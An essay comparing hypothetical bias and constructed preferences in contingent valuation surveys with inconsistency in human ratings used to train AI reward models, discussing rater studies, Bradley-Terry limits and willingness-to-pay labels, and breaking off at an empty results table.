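The follow-up question in the Alaska survey weakens these incentives. After hearing a second price, a respondent may conclude that the price is negotiable. Someone who values the plan at $80 might say yes at $30 and then no at $60, hoping to get it for $30. Estimates that use both answers are usually lower than estimates that use only the first, so the follow-up probably made Alaska's total smaller. Researchers accept this because a single answer shows only whether a person's value is above or below one price, so a precise estimate from single answers takes a large sample. The single question is nonetheless a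 common format, according to *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025).

Questions about donations create different incentives. Suppose a charity asks whether people would each give $30 to protect a river. Someone who cares about the river has an incentive to say yes, because that encourages the charity to start an appeal. Once it begins, they can give nothing and hope that others give enough. The survey then overstates what the river is worth to people, and the donations understate it. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, question treating the difference between the survey and the donations as the survey's error.

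Free riding is a fair objection to using the donation studies to estimate the size of the error, but it is weaker as an explanation of why people behave this way. In the Montana results, fewer people gave, but those who did gave about as much. That is consistent with free riding, and equally consistent with people meaning to give and not getting around to it.

The theory also predicts that shoppers will overstate their interest in a new product, since saying yes may bring it to the shops and they can decide later whether to buy it. For products already on sale, shoppers should instead exaggerate how much they mind the price, in the hope of lowering it. The strawberry result doesn't fit this second prediction well, because strawberries weren't new and people still said they would buy more than they did. Respondents may have thought their answers wouldn't affect anything, in which case the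 theory doesn't apply.

### Asking for an amount

Economists once expected enormous answers from surveys that asked people to name the most they would pay. Naming a huge sum is the best strategy for someone who believes that their own bill is fixed, that the good is worth more to them than the bill, and that the government will add up the amounts and act if the total is large enough. But Carson, Groves and Machina find little evidence that people think governments decide this way.

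Other beliefs lead to lower answers. Someone who suspects that the government will charge people more if they offer more has a reason to offer less. Someone who thinks the government will only count how many people value the good above its cost should name the cost. Under nearly all of these beliefs, people who value the good at less than it would cost them should answer zero, since that does the most to stop the plan.

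When people are asked to name their own amount, many say zero, and the average is lower than with yes-or-no questions. The review of surveys and real decisions describes a study of water flows in the Grand Canyon in which estimated willingness to pay was $91 with yes-or-no questions, $46 when people picked an amount from a card, and $32 when they named their own.

Critics take such differences as a sign that people have no settled value to report. The incentive theory explains them without that assumption, but it isn't the only explanation. Some people who answer zero may not care about the Grand Canyon. Others may find it hard to name a price because they are used to deciding whether to accept one.

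### What if the answer changes nothing?

When respondents think their answers won't affect anything, or don't care about the outcome, every answer leaves them equally well off. They might tell the truth or say whatever sounds generous. Carson, Groves and Machina argue that economic theory gives no reason to expect either honesty or dishonesty in this case, so they reject the claim, sometimes made by supporters of surveys, that people with nothing to gain from lying will tell the truth. A paid rater who will never use the AI may be in a similar position to these respondents.

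This makes the theory hard to refute with some of the best-known experiments. Cummings, Harrison and Rutström found that people overstated what they would buy, compared with what they bought when they had to pay. Carson and Groves reply that the comparison is irrelevant if participants thought their answers didn't matter, and that the theory predicts overstatement for a private good if participants thought they did. The result fits the theory in either case, so it does little to test it.

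Votes with compulsory payment are a better test, because the theory makes a definite prediction about them. In one type of experiment, the researcher sets how much the good is worth to each person. Taylor and colleagues privately told each participant how much cash they would receive if a vote passed. If it passed, everyone would also have to pay $5, however they had voted. Poe and Vossler combined four studies of this kind and found that 556 of 603 votes, or 92 percent, matched the voter's own interest. Most mistakes came when less than a dollar was at stake. Students in Northern Ireland were an exception, and often voted against their interest with $2 at stake, for reasons no one has explained.

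The theory also predicts that people will vote the same way whether their vote will count or only might. Landry and List tested this at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. If a majority voted yes, everyone in the room would pay a set price and receive a ticket stub from a famous football game. In one version the result was binding. In another, a coin toss decided whether it would be, and in a third no money would change hands. Carson, Groves, List and Machina ran a similar experiment with stubs from a baseball game and rolled a die to vary the odds that the result would be binding. The table gives the percentage who voted yes.

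| Vote | Certain to count | 80% chance | 50% chance | 20% chance | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football stub, $5 | 33 | | 32 | | 84 |
| Football stub, $10 | 19 | | 20 | | 75 |
| Baseball stub, $10 | 46 | 41 | 48 | 44 | 60 |

Support hardly changed as the chance of the vote counting fell from 100 to 20 percent, then jumped when the vote became hypothetical. This is the strongest evidence for the theory, but each group had only about 45 to 100 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the binding and uncertain votes. Respondents to a national survey may also think it has well under a 20 percent chance of affecting policy.

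Cummings and Osborne-Taylor asked people in Georgia to vote on paying for booklets to inform poor people in New Mexico about toxic hazards. As the chance that the vote would be binding rose from zero to one, willingness to pay fell gradually, without the sudden change seen at the card show. Carson, Groves and Machina say that participants probably saw the vote as the start of a charity appeal, which gave them a reason both to promise too much and to let others pay. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. Repeating the experiment with a good that participants would not associate with a charity appeal would help test it.

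### Can researchers correct the answers?

Researchers could divide every answer by a fixed number, and NOAA, the agency that appointed Arrow and Solow's panel, had a rule of thumb of dividing by two. Ash, Murphy and Stevens (2004), in *Hypothetical Bias in Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation Studies*, warn that a fixed divisor could mislead, because for public goods the bias grows with the price. The football stubs show the same pattern. Hypothetical support was about two and a half times real support at $5 and four times at $10, so no single divisor would have corrected both.

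A more common remedy, which economists call "cheap talk," is to warn respondents about the bias before they answer. Some respondents are told that more people vote yes in surveys than in real votes. Others are only asked to think about their budget and make sure they could pay. Carson and Groves report that experiments with these warnings have produced erratic results. They argue that this is to be expected, because if respondents already do best by answering truthfully, a warning should change their answers only by changing what they believe about the good or the payment. For example, someone who hears that others say yes and then vote no may suspect that the program is worse than it sounds.

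Researchers also tend to judge a warning by whether it lowers the estimate, so a script that only made people suspicious would count as a success. Asking people to check their budget is easier to defend because it may make them more careful, but it draws attention to the cost and not the benefits.

Other researchers ask respondents how certain they are and discount the less certain yes answers. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* lists this correction and cheap talk among the factors that affect the size of the gap. But asking about certainty can itself create doubt. Carson and Groves describe an experiment by Vossler and McKee in which participants expressed uncertainty about their answers even when they had nothing to be uncertain about.

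An oath to answer honestly might stop some people from exaggerating to please an interviewer, but it can't help with people who sincerely expect to donate and later don't. When a vote makes payment compulsory, people already have an incentive to answer honestly.

The incentive theory suggests that surveys should convince people their answers count. Vossler and Evans asked students to vote on whether their group would pay for a recycling container on campus. Some votes were binding and some were hypothetical. In a third version, the experimenters said that they would use the votes as advice and that more yes votes would make the container more likely, but they did not say how they would decide. This is close to what a government survey can honestly tell people. Estimated willingness to pay was about twice as high in the hypothetical vote as in the binding one, but the advisory and binding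 votes did not differ by a statistically detectable amount.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes from a survey about water quality in Iowa's lakes. Herriges and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from one to five, how likely the survey was to affect policy. Fewer than 7 percent chose one, meaning no effect. Their willingness to pay differed from everyone else's. Among the other respondents, willingness to pay did not depend on how much influence they expected to have. This matches the ticket-stub experiments, but the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. People who think the government ignores surveys may differ in other ways, including how much they want it to spend on lakes.

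None of these remedies is reliable enough for researchers to ignore the bias. Foster and Burrows (2017) reviewed the earlier meta-analyses and wrote that neither those studies nor the wider literature offered definitive insights for eliminating it. Letting answers influence a real decision has the best experimental support, but a researcher can't achieve that with a better script if nobody in government plans to consider the results.

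### Goods on which nobody votes

Critics can accept that the Rhode Island survey was accurate and still doubt that this is much evidence about the Alaska survey, because the villagers were voting on their own tap water, while most people in the Alaska survey were valuing a coast they would never see. Carson himself notes that the United States has no national ballots on such questions, and that state and local ones are rare. Researchers have no other way to check passive-use values, though Arrow and colleagues point out that this would be a problem for any method.

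Defenders can answer that the incentives don't depend on whether people use the good. If the tax is compulsory and the answer may affect the outcome, a person who values the coast at $50 has the same reason to say yes at $30 as a person who values tap water at $50. This argument holds if the person already places a value on the good. The experiments with cash payments can't test whether people do, because the researchers told participants what the good was worth to them.

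People can also have a reason to answer honestly without having a reason to think carefully. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Quantification* argues that respondents lose nothing by being wrong, so they have little reason to work out an accurate answer. One household among 90 million could hardly expect to change the outcome, so it would lose almost nothing by answering carelessly. The same is true of a voter in a large election, so a survey could predict a referendum well because people rely on the same quick impression in both.

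Hausman thinks people often invent their survey answers on the spot. If voters do this too, and reach similar answers, survey results would match ballot results just as closely as if everyone had already known what the coast was worth to them.

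## Did people hold a value before they were asked?

Diamond and Hausman blamed the failures of contingent valuation on "an absence of preferences," which no questionnaire could fix. Carson and other defenders blamed poor surveys, and pointed out that when shoppers make odd purchases, economists don't usually conclude that they have no preferences.

### Working out a preference on the spot

Many psychologists hold a view between these two, that people have feelings and beliefs that bear on a question but often no ready answer to it. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper that applies this research to AI training, credits the idea to the psychologist Paul Slovic. On this view, rewording a question can change the answer by bringing different things to mind. For example,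 people choose differently when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

Preference reversals are more troubling for economists, because the options stay the same and only the kind of answer changes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported them in 1971, using bets. Suppose one bet gives a 90 percent chance of winning $10, and another gives a 10 percent chance of winning $90. Both pay $9 on average. Someone asked to choose between them takes the safer bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they say $8 for the safer one and $12 for the long shot.

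Suppose a person prices a long shot at $12 and a safer bet at $8, but chooses the safer bet when offered both. If the prices reflect what the bets are worth to them, they should have chosen the long shot. No single set of values produces both answers. A common explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they price a bet, and more on the chance of winning when they choose between bets.

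A researcher who asked only for choices, or only for prices, would not notice the conflict. The same could happen when people rate AI replies. If a developer asks one group to pick the better of two replies and another group to score each reply out of 100, the groups might favor different replies. Collecting more answers of either kind wouldn't show which kind to trust.

### Paying for a coast and selling it

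Hausman lists the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept among the method's long-standing problems. People often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If they had a settled value for it, one might expect the two amounts to be close.

Economic theory predicts that willingness to pay and willingness to accept compensation will be close when a price changes and people can decide how much to buy. But Carson cites a 1991 proof by Michael Hanemann that the gap can be very large for a public good, because everyone gets the same amount and may have nothing to replace it with. A household can't pay more than it has to save the only wild coast in its country. The amount it would accept for losing the coast has no such limit, because nothing it could buy with the money may make up for the loss. A household with perfectly settled preferences could therefore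 be willing to pay at most $500 to save the coast and still refuse $50,000 as compensation for losing it.

Psychologists have a different explanation. In prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and losses matter more to them than equal gains. People asked about payment see the coast as something to gain, and people asked about compensation see it as something to lose. If this is right, whoever writes the questionnaire can change the value by choosing the starting point.

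The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Carson cites an analysis by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell, who pooled earlier studies and found gaps of similar size in surveys and in market-based tests. This is good evidence that surveys don't create the gap, but it doesn't show that people had a value in mind in either setting.

### Dollars as a way of expressing an attitude

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade thought economists were misreading survey answers. They thought a dollar amount mostly expresses an attitude, meaning how strongly someone likes or dislikes something. Two people who are equally upset about an oil spill may answer $20 and $200, because they have no standard for converting distress into dollars.

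This view fits several of the odd results. Dollar answers vary enormously between people and barely respond to the number of birds, but they correlate with other measures of how much people care, such as ratings of a problem's importance. So on this view, people aren't making up their answers from nothing. A survey might reliably show that the public minds an oil spill more than litter on a beach, while its dollar total for the spill could still be meaningless. That is a serious problem for a court, which needs the total, but it would matter less to a developer who only wants to know which of two replies is better.

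### "Hopeless" and the replies to it

The panel led by Arrow and Solow was cautiously favorable in 1993. Carson quotes its verdict that well-conducted studies could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process," which leaves a court room to dispute and adjust the results. The panel also wanted surveys for lawsuits to pass a scope test and to use in-person interviews by professionals, which are expensive.

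Carson thinks many of the bad results come from researchers who skipped this kind of work. The questionnaire for the Alaska survey was 39 pages long, with another 14 pages of maps and photographs and 10 pages of cards and figures. Stopping shoppers in a mall to ask what they would pay to save a sea otter is a very different method.

Hausman wrote in 2012 that he had at first been "dubious but somewhat more optimistic" about the survey method than Diamond, who had considered it hopeless from the start. After twenty years and millions of dollars of research, he had come to agree with Diamond. He also examined a prominent study by recognized experts, which should have had few of the usual problems, and found its answers implausible and inconsistent. Until researchers solved these problems, he wanted the surveys to have "zero weight in public decision-making".

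Haab and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, answered that there was no good reason to dismiss contingent valuation, but they didn't claim that the debate had been settled in its favor. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2016) agreed that the debate was still open and described the limits of current surveys. It has stayed open since then, and Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, updated a response to a critical book from 2017.

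The two sides also disagree about what governments should do without surveys. Hausman suggests leaving the matter to Congress, or having officials estimate the cost of restoring the damaged habitat. Carson objects that restoration cost has no direct connection to what the public lost. Taken to an extreme, this approach would let someone destroy all the wetlands in San Francisco Bay and make up for it with some prairie in Nebraska. Carson also makes the familiar objection that leaving a value out sets it at zero. But an invented number could be further from the truth than zero, so this argument only works if the survey answers contain some information.

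The restaurant vouchers already showed that purchases can be as inconsistent as survey answers. Carson adds that car dealers and phone shops routinely sell extras to customers who wouldn't otherwise have bought them.

Someone who buys a useless phone accessory can regret it and not buy another, so a shopper's preferences have a chance to settle. But someone who answers $30 in a survey about a distant coast never finds out whether that was too much. A constructed preference can still be worth something, as when a juror who had no opinion before a trial has a well-founded one after it. But it is useful evidence only if it doesn't depend much on incidental features of the question, such as its wording or the order of the options. AI developers can test this directly by asking the same person more than once and varying those features.

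### Asking the same rater twice

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Political scientists have worried about non-attitudes since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Some respondents seemed to answer almost at random. People may answer without having an opinion because they want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The distribution of answers can change greatly when a survey lets them say "I don't know."

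Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked with chatbots and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. Most RLHF datasets can't show whether raters are consistent, because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice, but these two contain enough identical or similar items to check.

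To find similar prompts, the researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They scored how similar each pair of embeddings was, with 1 meaning a match. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7 percent) were.

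Both percentages probably exaggerate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies. In the others, the rater may have liked one reply more. In a much wider pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs, described in an appendix to the paper, 55 percent were inconsistent, and that figure barely changed whether the prompts had to be identical or only loosely similar. This suggests that much of the inconsistency in the wider pool comes from raters giving different scores to different replies, as they are supposed to.

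The 35.7 percent figure from PluriHarms has a similar problem. All 673 comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought only three of these pairs asked for the same thing. In one of the other four, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its students. The researchers expected people to rate the second as more harmful, and on average people did, by 23 points. Across those four pairs, about 106 comparisons showed a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction. The 35.7 percent includes these comparisons, even though the people who made them had noticed a real difference.

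The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. Of 281 comparisons, 71 percent differed by 15 points or less, and 17 percent differed by more than 30. In the most extreme case, two prompts asked in different technical terms how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one person scored the first 100 and the second 0. That person may have had no stable view about such requests, or may have misunderstood one of them or entered a score by mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people without technical knowledge may struggle to judge how harmful such a request is. Such a rater could have clear values and still give inconsistent scores.

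For PRISM, they also looked at the 44 cases where the same person had given an identical reply, to the same prompt and from the same model, scores that differed by at least 15 points. They sorted these cases into four categories by judging, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
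| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Mistake in the rating task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a user's political statement | 63 and 85 |

The greeting is a convincing example because it is hard to imagine a change of values that would raise the same reply's score from 10 to 100. The scores might still have depended on something other than the reply, such as how good the previous replies were. By contrast, a rater could reasonably see the neutral reply about Kanye West as balanced on one day and evasive on another.

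The proportions in the table are much less informative than the examples. The researchers assigned the categories themselves and say that others might classify borderline cases differently. They consider it encouraging that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges turned out to be non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to decide what counted as a non-attitude. They also started only from inconsistent cases, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, which is weak support for the paper's claim that these problems are common in the judgments that matter most for AI.

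### What averaging removes

Developers can reply that they don't need each rater to be consistent, because random errors cancel when many people answer.

Two pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms show when averaging across raters removes their inconsistencies. One pair was about how to look for security weaknesses in an app. For that pair, 22 percent of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the inconsistencies went in both directions and canceled out. The reactor pair had a similar share of inconsistent raters, 24 percent, but its average scores were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording shifted those ratings mostly in one direction, so adding more raters would only give a more precise estimate of the 15-point difference.

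Suppose each rating is the value the developer wants to measure, plus a shift b that raters share, plus an independent random error of typical size s. The average of n ratings then has a typical random error of s/√n. Collecting a hundred times as many ratings reduces the random error to a tenth of its size but doesn't change b.

Non-attitudes can produce either kind of error. Suppose 60 percent of raters have a real view about two replies, and 70 percent of those prefer reply A. If the other raters choose at random, A gets 62 percent of the picks. A reward model fitted with the formula given earlier (with β = 1) would still favor A, but by 0.49 points instead of 0.85. If B is longer and the raters with no view all pick it for that reason, A gets only 42 percent and the reward model would score B higher. When raters tend to pick whichever reply comes first, developers can keep that habit from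 favoring either reply by showing the two in random order. Random order doesn't help with length, because the longer reply is longer wherever it appears.

A small shared shift can also grow during training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers what would happen if stressful working conditions changed what raters prefer. In one illustration, 20 percent of ratings come from raters in such conditions, who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of reply. This raises that kind of reply's overall share of picks by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. If raters would otherwise have split evenly, the reward model gives it an advantage of about 0.12.

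Developers usually train the AI to seek a high reward while penalizing it for moving too far from its original behavior. For an ideally trained model, an extra 0.12 in reward multiplies the odds of producing the favored reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty of 0.1, the odds more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's numbers are illustrative, and they don't have evidence that stress affects raters this way. But the calculation applies to any shift that raters share, including one caused by the wording of the instructions.

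Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency in PluriHarms is systematic. They found that more consistent raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. They also simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority vote whether a prompt was harmful. In these simulations, they report, filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts.

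This result is weaker than the greeting and reactor examples. According to an appendix to the paper, 17 prompts flip when the panels contain only the more consistent raters, and 11 flip when they contain only the less consistent ones. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6 percent seems to be the two counts added together. Filtering out the less consistent raters flipped only 17 prompts, or about 11 percent. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, and that number would be the natural comparison.

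The measure of consistency in this analysis is also doubtful, because it doesn't use repeated or equivalent prompts. For each type of harm, the researchers divided the variation in a rater's scores within that type by the variation across random prompts the rater had scored. But prompts about the same type of harm can differ a lot. A rater who scores a mild one at 20 and a severe one at 90 may be judging carefully but will look inconsistent, while a rater who thinks everything of that type is very harmful will give scores near 100 and look consistent. This alone could explain why "consistent" raters seem stricter. The researchers also found that their measure varied more between types of harm than between raters, as one would expect if it partly reflected the prompts.

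They didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it's an open question whether filtering or weighting would improve one. So the study gives good reason to repeat some questions, but it doesn't show that inconsistent ratings have made any AI worse.

### Changing one's mind about kidneys

An inconsistent rater may also have had a good reason to change their mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, a question people are likely to take seriously. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life the patient would gain, the number of children they supported, their time on the waiting list and whether they had committed violent crimes.

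Each session contained 60 such choices. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people wouldn't recognize them. The researchers analyzed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed the attention checks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case.

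That is a lot of inconsistency for a decision about who gets a kidney, but it is well below what guessing would produce. The researchers counted how often people departed from their more common answer to each case. Each case came up between six and ten times, so someone who tossed a coin would have scored about 34 to 38 percent. Most people therefore seem to have brought something stable to the question.

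As one would expect, people's answers were less stable when the features were more evenly balanced between the two patients. In the easiest cases, where seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other, people rarely changed their answers. Answers were also less stable among people who took more features into account and among those who took longer to decide.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. Some people relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. The least stable group, 153 people, kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave them. A model trained on an individual's choices made the wrong prediction 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the most stable one. For three of the four sessions used for training,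 predictions for this group also got worse as time passed.

The people who simplified their decisions may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what they believed. Their earlier answers are better evidence of their values if they were tired, and their later answers are better evidence if they were working it out. Both explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more choices of this kind won't show which is right. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers also need to know people's reasons. A developer could, for example, show people two of their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. People may invent a reason afterwards, but an explanation such as "I was rushing" still gives the developer information that can't be learned from the choice alone.

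The study has limits. Fewer than a third of the 1,410 participants completed enough sessions and passed the checks, and those who did may have been more careful than the average paid rater. The participants were also members of the public making imaginary decisions, and doctors who make such decisions for a living might be more consistent.

### Telling them apart

A single answer from a rater could reflect a non-attitude, a constructed preference or a settled view that other people don't share. To tell which, a developer has to vary the question and look at the pattern of answers.

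| What lies behind the answer | Same question, later | Same meaning, new wording | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers change at random | Answers change at random | Many people choose "no opinion" if they can |
| Constructed preference | Answers may change | Many people move in the same direction | The reasons people give change with the wording |
| Real disagreement | Each person mostly repeats their answer | Each person mostly repeats their answer | People understand the question alike and still differ |

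Asking a question twice doesn't separate the first two rows. The rater who scored the reply about Kanye West 87 and 54 saw the same words both times, and Ghafouri and colleagues still called the preference behind those scores constructed, because there were two sensible ways to judge the reply. Changing the wording is more useful. If half of the raters see one version and half see another, and the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is affecting the answers.

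Real disagreement is easy to confuse with a difference in how people understand the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will rate consistently, and they may not disagree about values at all. A developer who built a separate reward model for each of them would be solving the wrong problem. Asking a few raters what they think the word means, and then rewriting the instructions, would take less work.

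Checking for consistency doesn't have to cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example in which five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents apiece. Repeating 5 percent of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that raters don't simply remember their first answer.

It is less clear what developers should do with the results. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, which makes sense for greetings that nobody has views about. Removing every inconsistent rater is riskier. In the kidney study, the most stable people tended to rely on fewer features, so a developer who kept only them would favor people who decide by simple rules and lose many who struggled with hard cases. A rater who always picks the longer reply would also pass every repeat test. Developers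 can't identify unreliable raters in advance by age, education or politics either, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits explained almost none of the differences in their measure. Repeat tests are therefore probably more useful for finding questions that need rewriting than people to exclude.

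## Can picking the better of two answers show how much better it is?

Even a perfectly consistent rater reports only which reply is better, not how much better. People in the bird study could have offered more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, but a rater choosing between two replies can only pick one. The pick is the same whether the better reply removes a typo or removes medical advice that could kill someone. The format makes the answers insensitive to scope, regardless of the rater's psychology.

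Picks are ordinal feedback, which shows which output is better. Cardinal feedback also shows by how much.

### Turning picks into numbers

Developers do get numbers out of picks. Statisticians call the formula for raters given earlier the Bradley-Terry model, and it can be run backward. If a share p of raters picks A over B, then (with β = 1)

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60 percent pick A, for example, it scores 0.41 points higher.

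Suppose 95 percent of raters prefer a reply without a typo to the same reply with one, and 95 percent also prefer a reply without a dangerous medical error to one that contains it. In both cases, the gap between the two replies' scores is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. An AI trained on these scores therefore gains as much from fixing the typo as from fixing the medical error.

The model goes wrong here because it assumes that raters' random errors are about the same size in every comparison. It measures each gap relative to those errors, so the gap reflects how reliably people notice a difference and agree on it. A typo is trivial but easy to notice, so its gap can still be large. More raters wouldn't fix this. For the medical error to get a gap 100 times as large as the typo's, fewer than one pick in 10^127 could favor the answer containing the error.

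The result is worse if the medical error is hard to spot. If 70 percent of raters choose the safe reply, its advantage is only 0.85, less than a third of the advantage in the typo comparison.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a similar comparison. They had GPT-4, a leading model at the time, answer 40 general questions, sometimes with deliberate mistakes, and edited the answers where needed. Then 377 crowd workers and 20 experts compared the answers two at a time. Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, a system used in chess that is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale. The table shows ratings for answers of about 100 words.

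| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

One of the major errors was advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The crowd workers' ratings imply that they would prefer an answer with spelling errors to one with major factual errors only 52 percent of the time. For the experts, the figure is about 80 percent, although their ratings are rough because they judged only 200 pairs. The crowd workers may not have noticed the false statements, and if so, the result is weak evidence of how much they care about accuracy. But a reward model fitted to their choices would still penalize major factual errors and spelling errors about equally.

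### When the order isn't enough

Training makes some replies worse as it improves others, so developers need to know how much better one reply is than another, as well as which is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 test examples while they trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on raters' picks without a separate reward model. The model improved overall, but on 27 percent of the examples it ended up further from raters' picks than when it started.

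The strength of a preference also matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. Knowing that people prefer good results to mediocre ones, and mediocre ones to a catastrophe, isn't enough to decide which action to take, because the decision also depends on how much worse the catastrophe is.

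Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on the first prompt, which is worth 100 units. Model B has slightly better spelling or style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better by 99.6 units in total.

They also prove that no training method that uses only such picks can always find the best available model. Suppose two developers agree on which reply is better for every prompt, but one cares mostly about medical accuracy and the other mostly about style. Their picks would be identical, so any such method would give them both the same model. If the choice is between a model that is better at medicine and one that is better at style, one developer gets the wrong model.

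The proof doesn't show how often this happens or how much answer quality is lost. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study how much is lost. They treat a model as having a set of strategies for answering questions, and assume it can't always distinguish one kind of question from another. Suppose one strategy gives replies worth 1, 1 and 0 on three questions, and another gives replies worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The first wins two comparisons out of three, but the second has the higher total, 2.3 against 2. In the worst case, the best model outperforms the one trained on picks by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is true even with unlimited picks and no mistakes by raters, and Zhao and colleagues find that the problem remains when raters err in the way Bradley-Terry assumes.

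Both proofs are about raters who choose between replies to the same question, and so never compare the typo with the medical error. If raters instead chose between two whole models, or between fixing one mistake and fixing the other, their choices would reveal something about the trade-off. The missing information is how improvements on different questions compare, and asking raters for numbers is only one way to get it.

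### Asking raters what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum used willingness to pay to measure how much better one reply is than another. They hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of rating AI, and collected more than 25,000 judgments on pairs of replies from two public datasets. For each pair, the labelers picked the better reply and gave the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. This reportedly took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than just picking.

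The method then fits scores so that the difference between two replies' scores matches the stated amount. If a labeler would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another, the first counts five times as much. Some labelers name larger sums than others overall, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by how much they vary.

They made three checks on the data. First, they looked at the distribution of the amounts and found that it had a single peak but not the shape they say Bradley-Terry implies. This is weak evidence against the model, because the model's assumption is about errors in judging a given pair, not about the sizes of the gaps across thousands of different pairs.

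Second, they showed one randomly drawn example of a high amount and one of a low amount. The high amount, 6.34, was for a proper answer about data structures instead of a reply containing only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The low amount, 0.13, was for a somewhat more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family." Both amounts are sensible, but the spreadsheet error is obvious and harmless, so the example doesn't show that labelers would pay as much to remove a dangerous error in a fluent reply.

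The third check compared how well two models predicted amounts they had not seen in training. The average squared error was 56 percent lower for the model trained on stated amounts than for the one trained on picks. Whitfill and Slocum take this as a sign that the amounts contain real information. They probably do, but only the model trained on amounts had learned to produce numbers on the same scale, and that alone could reduce its error. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this problem. It is the correlation between the sizes of the predicted and true gaps, which doesn't change if every score is doubled.

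Training experiments are a better test of whether the amounts are useful. In the first, labelers judged the replies of two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. The method using stated amounts favored the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for the method using picks. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, but in 12 of these the labeler seems to have had no preference, so both counted as right. The method using amounts was right in 32 of the other 36.

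This is the strongest result in the paper because it compares the amounts with something the labelers judged separately. But Whitfill and Slocum say they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which makes it more likely that the result is due to chance.

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced people and supplied exact differences between replies. Training on these differences produced a mean reward 50 percent higher than training on picks. This result shows how useful perfect information about the strength of preferences would be, but not whether people can supply it.

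The third experiment trained a small language model on the labelers' real judgments. All the figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | Trained on picks | Trained on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
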